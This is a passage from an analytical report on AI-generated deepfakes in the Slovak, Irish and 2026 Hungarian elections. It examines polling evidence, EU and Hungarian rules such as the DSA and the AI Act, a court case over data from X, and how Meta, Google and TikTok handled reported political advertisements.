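The Slovak recording has become the standard example of a deepfake that changed an election. The Dial stated that it "swung" the vote. Demény and colleagues come close to saying the same. They cite two polls from the final week in which Smer, Robert Fico's party, led Progressive Slovakia by 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. Smer then won by 22.9 to 18 per cent, and they treat the wider gap as a visible effect of the recording.

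Sampling error alone could account for much of that gap. If two parties have shares *p* and *q* in a random sample of *n* people, the standard error of the lead is √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*). For shares of 23 and 18 per cent and a typical sample of 1,000:

- standard error: √((0.41 − 0.0025) / 1,000) ≈ 2.0 percentage points
- 95 per cent margin: 1.96 × 2.0 ≈ 4 percentage points either way

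The two polls missed the final lead of 4.9 points by 3.4 and 4.4 points. One miss is inside the margin of error and the other is just outside it. Because both polls erred in the same direction, a common cause is more likely than chance. Voters may have swung to Smer late, or both pollsters may have had trouble reaching a certain kind of voter.

The exit polls support the second explanation. They put Progressive Slovakia ahead, missing the real margin by more than five points. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so the recording could not have changed those people's votes after they were polled. The error must have come from who answered and what they told the interviewers. If the same problem affected the previous week's polls, Smer may have had most of its lead before the recording appeared.

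De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give a reason for such a polling error: distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to cooperate with pollsters. Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times the same explanation and said that, by the party's own analysis, it had done better than Smer among voters who decided in the last days. A defeated politician has good reason to blame a fake for the loss, so Valášek's denial carries some weight.

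Slovak polls have also gone wrong in the other direction. In the last Ipsos survey before the first round of the March 2024 presidential election, Peter Pellegrini, a former deputy of Fico's, led the pro-Western diplomat Ivan Korčok by 1.2 points. Korčok won the round by 5.5 points, so the poll missed by 6.7, more than either miss in 2023.

The size of the supposed effect is another difficulty. About three million Slovaks cast valid votes, so the gap between the polls and the result was roughly 100,000 to 130,000 votes. If people switched directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, half as many would have been enough, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. Still, if only tens of thousands heard the recording, nearly all of them would have had to switch. An audience of several hundred thousand would make an effect of this size possible, but the clip circulated mainly in Telegram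 channels that already supported Fico.

The clips are more likely to have mobilised voters than to have changed their minds. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK told The Times that they might have brought Progressive Slovakia's opponents to the polls even if they changed no minds. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, gives the recording a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative for lack of data. Turnout rose by 2.7 points, to 68.5 per cent, but a close race can also raise turnout.

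De Nadal and Jančárik think focusing on the recording obscures why people were receptive to it. Before the election, only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. A fake about vote-rigging confirmed what many people already thought. They do not conclude that deepfakes are harmless, pointing out that studies that find low exposure to misinformation often miss private messaging apps, and that politicians can give a fake more influence by sharing it as genuine.

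After the Hungarian election, the Political Capital researchers also became more cautious. Krekó and colleagues wrote only that the Slovak deepfakes "might have had an impact". The evidence supports that wording, because it doesn't show that the recording decided the Slovak election but leaves open a smaller effect.

### The four-point dip in Ireland

Demény and colleagues make a similar inference about Connolly. Her support in the polls peaked at 44 per cent on 21 October 2025 and was 40 per cent on 23 October, after the fake withdrawal had spread. For two polls of 1,000 people each, the 95 per cent margin of error on a change in support is about 4.3 points, so a dip of this size could occur even if nobody had changed their mind. Differences between polling companies would widen the margin.

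In the headline of the newspaper report they cite for the lower figure, Connolly "extends" a commanding lead. Her support could have fallen while her lead grew if the other candidates also lost support or more people were undecided. But a fake aimed only at Connolly should have narrowed her lead. Many of the interviews may also have taken place before the video had spread widely.

Even a poll with a much larger sample can be wrong by this much. The exit poll for Ireland's 2024 general election questioned more than 5,000 people and put Sinn Féin 1.6 points ahead of Fianna Fáil, but Fianna Fáil finished 2.9 points ahead, so the poll's estimate of the gap was off by 4.5 points. Connolly won the presidency with 63.4 per cent of first-preference votes. The video may have caused real confusion, as Krekó and colleagues still maintained in 2026, though they no longer mentioned the dip.

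Predictions about AI's effect on elections have tended to go further than the evidence supports. In March 2024 an Associated Press survey of early cases, carried by Fortune (2024), described AI as "supercharging" the threat of election disinformation. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects had not occurred and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

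### Was Hungary unprecedented in the EU?

Demény and colleagues claim that no EU country had yet seen deepfakes by "governmental actors" on such a scale. Their own comparison cases cannot test this claim, because the makers of the Slovak and Irish fakes are unknown, the German material came from an opposition party and a Russian-backed campaign, and the United States is not in the EU. Adding the Polish case would not test it either, because Civic Platform was in opposition. Georgia's government did campaign on fear of war, but the country is outside the EU and the known AI fakes there were anonymous.

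The claim also depends on how "deepfake" is defined. Of the eleven pro-government entries in the catalogue of Hungarian videos, eight are deepfakes in the strict sense, because they show Magyar, Zelensky or von der Leyen in invented situations. The cartoon, the Santa Claus video and the soldier film are not. Counting only the eight deepfakes reduces the total from roughly 90 million plays to about 44 million.

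The term "governmental actor" matters even more. NEM's posts account for about 40 million of those 44 million plays, and posts by Fidesz and its politicians for under 4 million. NEM was not a government body, although governing-party politicians had helped to found it. However, the catalogue links to a copy of one video, in which von der Leyen tells Magyar where to drive, on the Hungarian government's own Facebook page, which strengthens the case for government involvement. If the video's 9.2 million plays belong to that copy, the share of Fidesz and the government rises to about 13 million.

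A proper comparison would apply one definition of a deepfake and one rule about proxies to every national election in the 27 EU member states since about 2023, when convincing fakes became cheap to make. Researchers would search the same platforms for the same number of months before each vote, and record the countries where they found nothing. They would count distinct videos separately from copies and advertisements, and divide the audience by the size of the electorate. They would also need a rule for anonymous accounts, because including the 3,000 videos that Lakmusz counted in Hungary would completely change the total.

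Nobody has published such a count, and Krekó and colleagues added no new comparison when they repeated the claim after the election. The claim is still plausible, because a government campaign with tens of millions of plays would be hard to overlook in another EU country, and no comparable example has come to light. The research supports calling Hungary the largest known case.

### Sponsor, duration and openness

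Hungary stood out because its own government spread AI content. Orbán posted AI videos as prime minister, including one from 2025 that, according to The Sun Malaysia, showed Hungarian soldiers leaving for Ukraine and returning in coffins. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described state-funded billboards in Budapest with an AI image of a sinister, smiling Zelensky. Bulcsú Hunyadi of Political Capital told a conference in June that Hungary's disinformation was largely a domestic problem that political decision-makers had financed, according to *Regards croisés sur les campagnes électorales hongroises et françaises de 2026* in Le Journal Francophone de Budapest. The French speaker at the event came from Viginum, a state service that protects France against foreign digital interference. A campaign by the French government would fall largely outside that mandate.

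The Hungarian campaign also lasted far longer than the others. In August 2025, eight months before the vote, Telex was already writing about Fidesz's AI videos and the hundred million forints' worth of advertising for them. The Slovak and Irish fakes relied on the lack of time for a reply. Magyar had months to respond, but Fidesz and NEM also had time to keep repeating the same few stories about war, pensions and taxes in new videos, even after earlier clips had been fact-checked.

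Most of the Hungarian content in the catalogue came from known publishers. Balázs Orbán, for example, openly posted the pension deepfake, whereas Slovak police were still investigating the origin of the recording there more than a year later. Fidesz was inconsistent, however, about disclosing its use of AI. Trump had already shared AI images under his own name in 2024 and later posted fabricated videos as president, and The Sun Malaysia presents Viktor Orbán as following his example. But no other government in the EU is known to have openly published so much of this material over so long a period.

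German elections in September 2026 did not follow the Hungarian pattern. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, a deepfake newsreader on YouTube warned without basis that the established parties might manipulate postal votes to cheat the AfD of victory. It was one of many such videos, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026). Euronews' *AI-generálta politikai álszakértők "elemzik" a német belpolitika fejleményeit az interneten* (2026) reported on a large network of videos with AI-generated "experts" on German politics. Euronews' *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) reported on fake videos that fuelled allegations of fraud. In Berlin, a local start-up tried to counter disinformation campaigns around the city's election, according to Átlátszó's *Egyre profibb orosz dezinformáció támadja Németországot* (2026). The newsreader and the experts resemble the invented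 presenters on Hungary's anonymous TikTok accounts more than anything Orbán posted.

More similar cases followed in the United States. In the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, Republican candidates used AI to attack their Democratic rivals, with only modest success by early October, according to n-tv's *Verzweifelte Republikaner greifen auf KI-"Lügen" zurück* (2026). Hautkapp (2026), in *KI-Lügen im US-Wahlkampf*, described false faces and invented confessions. A fact-check by the Austrian news agency APA, *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026), found AI-altered videos in which celebrities seemed to recommend candidates, two years after a fake endorsement of Trump by Taylor Swift.

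## Which European and Hungarian rules applied during the campaign

Most of the Hungarian AI videos with large audiences came from known publishers, so the authorities did not have to trace anyone before applying the law. Suppose that on election day, 12 April 2026, a party had posted a realistic AI video of a rival candidate on Facebook without labelling it as AI-generated. The table shows what each rule would have required in that case, and of whom.

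| Rule | Who had to act | What it required | Position on 12 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Facebook | Assess and reduce risks to elections | Applied |
| Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Commitment 15 | Platforms that had signed it | Detect harmful deepfakes and warn users | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 5 | AI tool provider; party | Not offer or use certain manipulative systems | Applied since 2 February 2025 |
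| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of systems intended to influence elections | Control risks, check data, ensure human oversight | Did not apply; now due on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI tool provider | Add a machine-readable mark | Did not apply until 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Party | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Did not apply until 2 August 2026 |
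| TTPA | Advertiser and Facebook, if the video ran as an advertisement | Name the sponsor | Applied since 10 October 2025 |
| Hungarian Criminal Code, Section 226/A | Party | Not make false recordings that could damage a reputation | Applied |

On election day, therefore, nobody had a specific legal duty to label the video as AI-generated.

### What the DSA required of Facebook

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. These include negative effects on elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changes to their algorithms or content moderation. Both duties have applied to Facebook and the other platforms in the first group since late August 2023. The DSA as a whole has applied since 17 February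 2024.

Neither article bans deepfakes or sets a deadline for removing them. Article 35 lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure, but a platform can choose others. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, stressed in November 2025 that systemic risks arise from a platform's design and large-scale effects rather than from individual pieces of content, as Pingen (2026) reports in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Facebook could therefore leave up one unlabelled deepfake without breaching Article 35, but overlooking hundreds would be evidence that its measures did not work.

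The candidate in the video could also report it to Facebook as illegal. The DSA requires platforms to provide a way to do this and to explain their decisions. But the DSA does not define what is illegal, so the report would have to rely on another law, such as the Hungarian rules on defamation.

Only the European Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35 against the largest platforms, and it had completed little enforcement before the Hungarian vote. It issued its first decision against any company for breaching the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. According to Pingen, that decision concerned misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. After Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok handled election risks, and that investigation was still running a year later. Proceedings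 of that length are too slow to correct a platform's failures during a campaign, though the Commission can still punish them afterwards.

In Commitment 15 of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, companies that develop AI systems or spread AI-generated content promise to warn users about harmful deepfakes and to look for them proactively. The code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in July 2025, but Demény and colleagues explain that its individual measures are still not mandatory. A very large platform can ignore Commitment 15 if it reduces the risk effectively in some other way.

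### Bans and high-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, beginning with its bans. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make informed decisions and cause significant harm.

A regulator would have found it hard to prove that a campaign deepfake fit that description. The makers of the film about the soldier's execution used Google's AI models, general tools that produce frightening scenes only on request. The regulator would also have had to show that the film materially distorted viewers' behaviour and that significant harm followed or was likely. Demény and colleagues place deepfakes in the act's "limited risk" category, which permits them but requires disclosure.

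The act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers must assess whether these systems meet the act's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and certain users must also examine the systems' effects on fundamental rights. When Hungarians voted, these rules were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national arrangements for checking the systems were late.

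Even after that date, the category will probably exclude an ordinary video generator because of the word "intended". It fits a tool sold to parties for writing personalised messages to undecided voters much better. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will in most cases be covered only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards.

The same regulation added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and neither deals with political deepfakes.

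### The duty to label deepfakes

Article 50 divides labelling duties between the company behind the AI tool and the person or organisation using it. The company must mark the tool's output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. The user, whom the act calls the deployer, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. Deployers can be private individuals, organisations or public authorities, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, so a party, NEM or a ministry could have been one.

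The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. The European Commission's *Article 50* still requires the maker to disclose the AI content, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

The act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The clip in which Magyar seems to discuss pension cuts would clearly qualify. Von der Leyen's red-telephone call probably would not, because few people could mistake it for a recording. The soldier film is harder to classify because its characters are invented and Hungarian experts disagreed about how real it looked.

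Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, sixteen weeks after the election. During the campaign, on 5 March, the Commission published a second draft of a voluntary code of practice suggesting practical ways to comply, and it published the final version on 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). On 20 July it adopted guidelines on who has to disclose what.

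The July amendment gave providers whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, which took effect on schedule. A breach can now cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

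A party that posted the same video today would therefore have to disclose that it was made with AI. Facebook would still have no such duty under the AI Act, which covers making and using AI systems but not distributing what others have made with them. Demény and colleagues consider this a serious gap. They want binding rules that require platforms to take steps to identify AI content, and they recommend that platforms refuse to advertise harmful or unlabelled deepfakes.

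It is also uncertain how much a labelling duty would have changed in Hungary. OSCE/ODIHR election observers found that Fidesz's post of the soldier film and Orbán's post of the telephone scene were both marked as AI-generated, although EDMO's brief had called both videos unlabelled. Article 50 should reduce such disputes because it requires clear disclosure by the time people first see the content.

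### Hungarian law

Hungary had no labelling rule of its own for AI content. Parties and private individuals did not have to disclose their use of AI. Broadcasters and other media providers had to give accurate information, but they did not have to label AI content. Demény and colleagues explain that Hungarian law is technologically neutral, meaning that it judges what a person has done rather than the tool they used. Depending on its content, a deepfake can amount to defamation, slander or misuse of personal data, and the victim can also sue under the Civil Code for an attack on their dignity.

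Section 226/A of the Criminal Code comes closest to a rule against deepfakes. It criminalises creating a false audio or visual recording that could damage someone's reputation, and it applies whether the maker used AI or ordinary editing software.

This protection had two weaknesses in a campaign. Prosecutors and courts act after publication, often long after. Magyar's complaint about the pension clip had led to no reported charge or ruling by election day, more than five months later. The offence also protects people's reputations, so it is a poor fit for the soldier film, which frightened voters with invented characters.

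Election law offered a faster route. Campaign publications must name their publisher and the person responsible for them, and anyone entitled to object can report a suspected breach to the National Election Commission. According to OSCE/ODIHR, the commission received 62 complaints about social media content, 14 of them about a single AI video. But the detailed rules on political advertising were written for broadcasters and the press, and Hungarian law does not treat social media platforms as either. It is unclear whether the commission can order a platform to remove content it has found unlawful.

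An opposition candidate also had reason to doubt that the commission would be impartial. Governing parties had elected or delegated most of its members, and the observers saw these members regularly vote as a bloc. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the cases brought before election day, often with questionable reasoning. Its decisions on the substance of complaints largely favoured Fidesz or went against the opposition. Higher courts overturned some of those decisions.

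### The media authority and its round table

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the online services based there and works with the Commission on the largest platforms. In Hungary the coordinator is the president of the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH). No very large platform is based in Hungary. Meta's European company is in Ireland, so the Hungarian coordinator does not supervise it.

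After the soldier film appeared in February, NMHH received several emails asking it to intervene, and the chairman of a Hungarian party sent NMHH's president a series of open letters. NMHH replied in a public notice that it could neither judge the film nor order Facebook to remove it. In its post-election report, NMHH adds that many people had reported the film to Facebook but that the film was still online.

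NMHH was right about its powers. The DSA does not authorise a national coordinator to remove content, and the Commission alone supervises how the largest platforms handle risks to elections. But a coordinator can receive formal complaints about a foreign platform and pass them on. According to NMHH, nobody filed one about the film. OSCE/ODIHR reports that NMHH expected people to use the platform's own complaint procedures first, which made such a complaint less likely during a short campaign. On 23 February one person went directly to EU authorities, calling the film "emotional terror" and a threat to the integrity of the election.

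NMHH had started preparing in the third quarter of 2025. It met separately with Meta, TikTok, Google, X and Microsoft between November and February. On 5 March it held a round table in Budapest with platforms, the Commission, election authorities and senior courts to discuss foreign interference, disinformation and deepfakes. Two companies said they would show users basic information about the election, and the platforms confirmed that NMHH could test the channels for sending them urgent reports. NMHH's account mentions no new commitment on AI videos by politicians.

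Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the meeting as a "purely voluntary initiative". But Agence Europe's *Hungary organises a round-table discussion with several online media platforms* (2026) called the aim of protecting the election "a tall order" when the prime minister himself was sharing AI-fuelled disinformation.

NMHH tested its reporting channels and put staff on call outside office hours from two weeks before the vote. It concluded in its report that it had received no indication of an incident or systemic risk that required it to act. That is weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The same report links to news stories about a pro-Fidesz troll network on Facebook and AI videos that kept returning to TikTok. NMHH did not consider it its job to look for such campaigns, so it relied on others to report them formally.

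The international observers judged the Hungarian authorities more severely. They reported that the institutions responsible for online activity held no regular joint meetings during the election period and published nothing about their preparations or actions. The Sovereignty Protection Office, a state body set up in 2023 whose powers had drawn international criticism, announced an investigation into Facebook on 18 March without consulting NMHH. The observers also found that political actors had used generative AI for "domestic disinformation" and to discredit opponents, including in videos about Tisza's alleged plans for higher taxes and conscription. The people they interviewed were more worried about manipulation from within Hungary than from abroad.

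The observers also criticised a lack of efforts to educate the public about disinformation. In its report, NMHH listed podcasts, articles and school programmes on deepfakes and false news, but acknowledged that some of this material was not specifically related to elections. Both accounts can be correct if the observers were looking for a public campaign about the manipulation happening at the time.

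NMHH wants lawmakers to decide which authority should deal with disinformation and foreign interference, and it cites the observers in support. With clearer responsibilities, complainants would at least have known where to go. Stronger powers would be riskier. The National Election Commission could already rule on campaign disputes, and the observers found that it used this power largely in the ruling party's favour. A national body with the power to remove videos could have shown the same bias against the opposition's content.

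### The right to data from X

Outside researchers can look for manipulation that the authorities miss, but they need data from the platforms to do so on a large scale. Article 40(12) of the DSA entitles them to data that is already public, such as posts, likes and follower numbers, if they are studying systemic risks. The platform itself checks whether they meet the conditions, whereas researchers who want internal data need approval from a regulator.

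Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, used this right on 5 November 2025 to apply to X for data from January to June 2026. It wanted to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around the Hungarian election. X refused on 12 December. DRI applied for an injunction five days later, but a Berlin regional court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

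The Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) overturned that decision on 17 February and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June without limits on quantity. It had to settle three disputed points:

- **Jurisdiction.** EU law allows people to sue over a wrongful act in the place where the damage occurs. The court reasoned that refusing access would damage the research in Berlin, where DRI planned to carry it out.
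- **Who counts as a researcher.** X called DRI an activist organisation with political objectives. The court held that civil society organisations can be researchers under the DSA even if they also pursue political aims.
- **Urgency.** An ordinary lawsuit would not have produced even a first judgment in time for the election.

DRI had lost a similar case over the 2025 German election because the court thought DRI had waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe that case in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They work for DRI and the Society for Civil Rights, which supported the lawsuit, and believe the new judgment is the first anywhere to recognise such a right to platform data. The judgment matters in practice because few research groups could afford to sue in Ireland, but other German courts do not have to follow it.

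Elon Musk, the owner of X, responded: "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* pointed out that the judgment concerned data about posts, not the algorithm. Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary Becomes the Latest Flashpoint Between EU and Elon Musk* presented the case as foreign interference, citing DRI's funding from the EU and the German and Dutch governments. X's lawyers also argued in court that the research was a way of interfering in the election.

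It is fair to scrutinise the researchers' funding, which the DSA requires them to disclose when they apply for data access. But access to public data does not let them remove a post or change who sees it. They could influence the campaign only by publishing their findings, which others could dispute.

The judgment was of limited practical use for the Hungarian election. It came 54 days before the vote, almost seven weeks into the period DRI wanted to study, although the order also covered posts from those weeks. A bigger limitation was that the order concerned X, which had about 790,000 monthly users in Hungary in the second half of 2025, compared with 7.1 million for Facebook, where Fidesz and NEM published their AI videos. The order did not bind Meta, so researchers seeking the same kind of data about Facebook would have had to apply separately and, if Meta refused, go to court again.

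## The EU rapid response system, what platforms did, and the charge of interference

Democracy Reporting International had to go to court for data from X. Reporting suspicious content to a platform was much easier. For five weeks around the election, some fact-checkers and civil society groups could do this through a priority channel, the rapid response system. Fidesz politicians and their American allies called the system an instrument of censorship, while the groups that used it complained that platforms ignored some of their reports and let removed advertisements return within a day.

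### From report to decision

The rapid response system is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement between platforms, fact-checkers and other organisations. In Measure 37.2, signatories commit to setting up a fast channel for elections and other special situations. They first tried it at the 2024 European elections. The code's question-and-answer page, *Elections*, explains the procedure.

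The channel opens four weeks before voting day, which in Hungary was Monday 16 March 2026. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said the 44 signatories had decided to open it the previous Friday, according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. When it opened, the best-known AI videos of the campaign had been online for four weeks to five months.

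Only EDMO and signatories that are not platforms may report content, so the Commission and national authorities may not. Two organisations, Political Capital and Lakmusz, supplied reports for this election as members of EDMO's Hungarian hub. Organisations can report a post, an account or a wider trend that they consider an urgent threat to the election, but they should first use the platform's ordinary reporting tool. They can also cite the rule they think someone has broken, as Lakmusz did when it reported unlabelled AI videos to Meta.

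The platform then compares the content with its own rules. Under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, platforms are "not committed to any specific enforcement action" and decide for themselves whether and how to act. In remarks printed by the Irish news site Gript, Regnier described the system as voluntary and said its users "can quickly flag potential interference". The system closed on 19 April, a week after the vote.

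Accounts of the Commission's role differ. The code's page limits it to logistical support, and NMHH, the Hungarian regulator, writes that the Commission takes no part in the cooperation. But *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, the main study of how platforms handled the Hungarian reports, states in a footnote that the Commission activates and coordinates the system. The code's description is the better authority on its rules. Still, a Commission spokesman announced the launch, so it is understandable that people thought the Commission had activated the system.

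The DSA gives the reports some indirect weight, because a platform that ignored every warning would find it harder to show that it had reduced the risks to the election. But the act does not require platforms to remove any particular post.

### What became of the reports

Alliance4Europe, a civil society group that tracks influence operations, published *The Enforcement Gap* with Political Capital in September 2026. The table shows what happened to the content that the two Hungarian organisations reported.

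| Platform | Reported by | Content reported | Removed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Political Capital | 1,739 items | 73% | Under a day on average; one to two hours on election day |
| Meta | Lakmusz | 86 web addresses | 77% | Typically under a day |
| Google | Political Capital | 15 advertisements | None | No written reply |
| TikTok | Political Capital | 105 accounts | None | "No violations"; cases appeared to close very quickly |

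Meta was by far the most responsive company, but it left about 470 of Political Capital's 1,739 items online. It removed 61 per cent of the advertisements. Political Capital saw no activity from Meta at weekends except on election day, a Sunday. An advertisement launched on a Friday evening could therefore run until Monday unless Meta's own filters caught it.

Meta was less consistent about unlabelled AI videos. Lakmusz reported three Facebook pages for publishing such videos of political figures, citing Meta's manipulated media policy, under which Meta adds an explanatory label to altered content that may mislead people. Meta labelled none of the videos. It removed two of the pages and did nothing about the third. Meta may have had another reason for removing the two pages, such as a false identity, but Voltsichina and colleagues report none. The removals support concerns about excessive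 moderation better than most of Fidesz's complaints do, because Meta went further than its policy required.

The 15 advertisements on Google promoted the Hungarian government's "National Petition". Political Capital had reported practically the same advertisements to Meta, which removed them. It reported the Google advertisements by email, but received no answer and saw none of them disappear. Because all 15 belonged to one campaign, a single decision by Google could explain why none disappeared, so the result is weak evidence of how Google treats political advertisements in general. Google's failure to reply is harder to excuse, because it could have told Political Capital if it thought the petition was not political.

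TikTok's case also concerned a single group of accounts. Context, the Romanian outlet that studied the comments on Orbán's livestreams, had identified 105 accounts that seemed to act together. TikTok replied that it had found no current violations. It later examined the reports further but did not explain what it had checked, so outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated and disagreed with Context or barely looked.

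Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that Google and TikTok may have breached Article 16 of the DSA, on how platforms handle reports. But Article 16 covers only illegal content, and they do not settle whether the content was illegal. An advertisement can break a platform's own ban without being illegal. An undeclared political advertisement might well be illegal under the TTPA, but somebody would have to make that case for the petition. The argument against TikTok is weaker still, because coordinated commenting is not automatically illegal.

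The removal rates have other limits. Three of the study's five authors work for Political Capital, which made most of the reports, and the other two work for an organisation in the same monitoring community, so they were judging how platforms handled reports from their own community. In such a study, a rejected report counts as a failure by the platform, even if the reporter was wrong. The study includes no independent check of the 1,739 items.

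The reporters also chose what to report, so the rates do not show how much of all prohibited content Meta removed. Including content that Meta's filters stopped before anyone noticed it would improve Meta's record, while including content that nobody found would worsen it. The study does not separate reports sent through the rapid response system from other reports, so it cannot show whether the priority channel worked faster than an ordinary complaint. It also does not give the number of people each item had reached before Meta acted.

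### Kutyakalandok: fifty days without a break

The study's most detailed case avoids some of these problems, because anyone can look up the advertisements in Meta's public library. Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") was one of the anonymous Facebook pages that targeted Pest County District 5, where the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was defending his seat. The page was created on 19 February 2026, ran its first advertisement the next day, and published nothing except advertisements.

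It promoted the local candidate of the Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP), a small satirical party, and attacked Tisza's candidate. MKKP denied any connection with it. The seat went to whoever won the most votes, so every opposition voter who switched from Tisza to MKKP would have helped Tuzson. Voltsichina and colleagues think the most likely purpose was to help him by splitting the opposition vote, but nobody has identified the operators.

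The page used five cartoon-style AI videos, and ran 121 advertisements for them:

| Message of the video | Dates in 2026 | Advertisements | Followed by a new one on the same or next day | Most running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza only barks, but the dog bites | 20 February – 13 March | 8 | 7 of 7 | 4 |
| Tisza does not save the goal | 12–31 March | 30 | 28 of 29 | 16 |
| Fidesz closes clubs, Tisza keeps silent, MKKP opens them | 1–8 April | 22 | 20 of 21 | 15 |
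| Tisza's candidate may be doing well out of Fidesz's "robbery" | 30 March – 9 April | 37 | 36 of 36 | 17 |
| If MKKP succeeds, the party goes on and cannabis is legal | 25 March – 10 April | 24 | 20 of 23 | 15 |
| All five | 20 February – 10 April | 121 | 111 of 116 (96%) | 17 |

Meta eventually classed all 121 advertisements as political and repeatedly stopped individual ones. Yet the page had at least one running every day from 20 February to 10 April. The operators ran several copies of a video at once, so that if Meta stopped one the others continued, and then launched more.

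The 96 per cent figure measures how often another advertisement for the same video began on the day one ended or the day after. It does not measure how often the operators responded to a removal, because Meta's library gives the first and last day on which an advertisement ran but often does not show whether Meta stopped it or it reached its planned end.

Launches this frequent make a high figure almost unavoidable. The operators launched the 37 advertisements for the fourth video on eight days: 30 and 31 March, and 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 April. Whichever day an advertisement ended during that period, there was a launch that day or the next. The figure for this video would therefore have been 100 per cent even if Meta had removed no advertisements and the operators had set the whole schedule in advance. The unbroken 50 days are better evidence that Meta's measures did not stop the campaign.

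The number of advertisements may itself be a sign that Meta was interfering with the campaign, since the operators would have had less reason to buy so many if Meta had left the advertisements alone. The page ran only eight in the first three weeks, then placed 113 between 12 March and 10 April, often ten in a day. Those for the fourth video lasted only one to three days each. This pattern fits Voltsichina and colleagues' description of enforcement as "a running cost rather than … a barrier".

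The three most widely seen advertisements reached 158,687, 133,729 and 113,164 accounts. All three figures exceed the constituency's electorate of about 76,000, so, as with the war films, many of the accounts probably belonged to people who could not vote there. Even so, the page could reach an audience large enough to influence a local race.

The page's campaign does not seem to have succeeded. MKKP won less than 1 per cent of the vote, and Tuzson lost to Tisza's candidate. But the page kept advertising until two days before the election, so Meta deserves little credit for the campaign's failure.

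### The same videos on other pages

Kutyakalandok was one of four such pages in the study. The other three were "Not our war" and "Not our path", which advertised AI war films, and Tiszta Jövőt! ("For a Clean Future!"), which imitated the branding of the Democratic Coalition. Together the four pages ran 662 advertisements. Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the same people ran all of them.

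Tiszta Jövőt! produced the only deepfakes of local candidates in this group. Its lifelike videos showed the Democratic Coalition's candidate, whom they promoted, and Tisza's candidate, whom they criticised. The Democratic Coalition disowned the page. One of the page's 50 advertisements reached 115,283 accounts. Meta's library does not record whether users saw an AI label, so nobody outside the company can check whether Meta followed its labelling policy.

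The war pages are better evidence than Kutyakalandok that operators were reacting to Meta. On 6 February "Not our war" launched ten advertisements for its film that ends with a mother and baby at a conscript's grave. Meta removed five within two to four days for violence and left the other five, with the same video and settings, running until 23 February. The operators then released a shorter version that began with an ultrasound scan instead of a helicopter being shot down, though violent scenes still followed. When Meta began removing the film as political advertising, which no edit could prevent, the operators went back to the original.

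In another film, a soldier is shot while drinking from a mug marked "Mr.", and his widow drops her matching "Mrs." mug when she learns of his death. "Not our war" launched ten advertisements for the film on 24 February, and Meta had removed them all by 28 February. That same day the film reappeared as an advertisement on "Not our path", a page created the day before. This advertisement ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 accounts before Meta stopped it on 24 March. There were two further batches of five advertisements, one of which was already running by 24 March, and Meta stopped each batch within days.

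Meta had evidently not connected the two pages, although both posted the same video and targeted the same area. Matching copies of a video is much easier than judging whether a new one is political. A system that checked new videos against those Meta had already rejected would have caught this one, whoever posted it.

Meta improved at removing individual advertisements. It removed one of the 70 that the page "Not our war" launched in January, 175 of the 233 in February and 65 of the 76 in March. The page stopped advertising on 7 March, nine days before the rapid response system opened, so the system cannot explain the improvement. Press coverage, reports through ordinary channels or changes to Meta's filters might explain it.

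### What the Commission has done since

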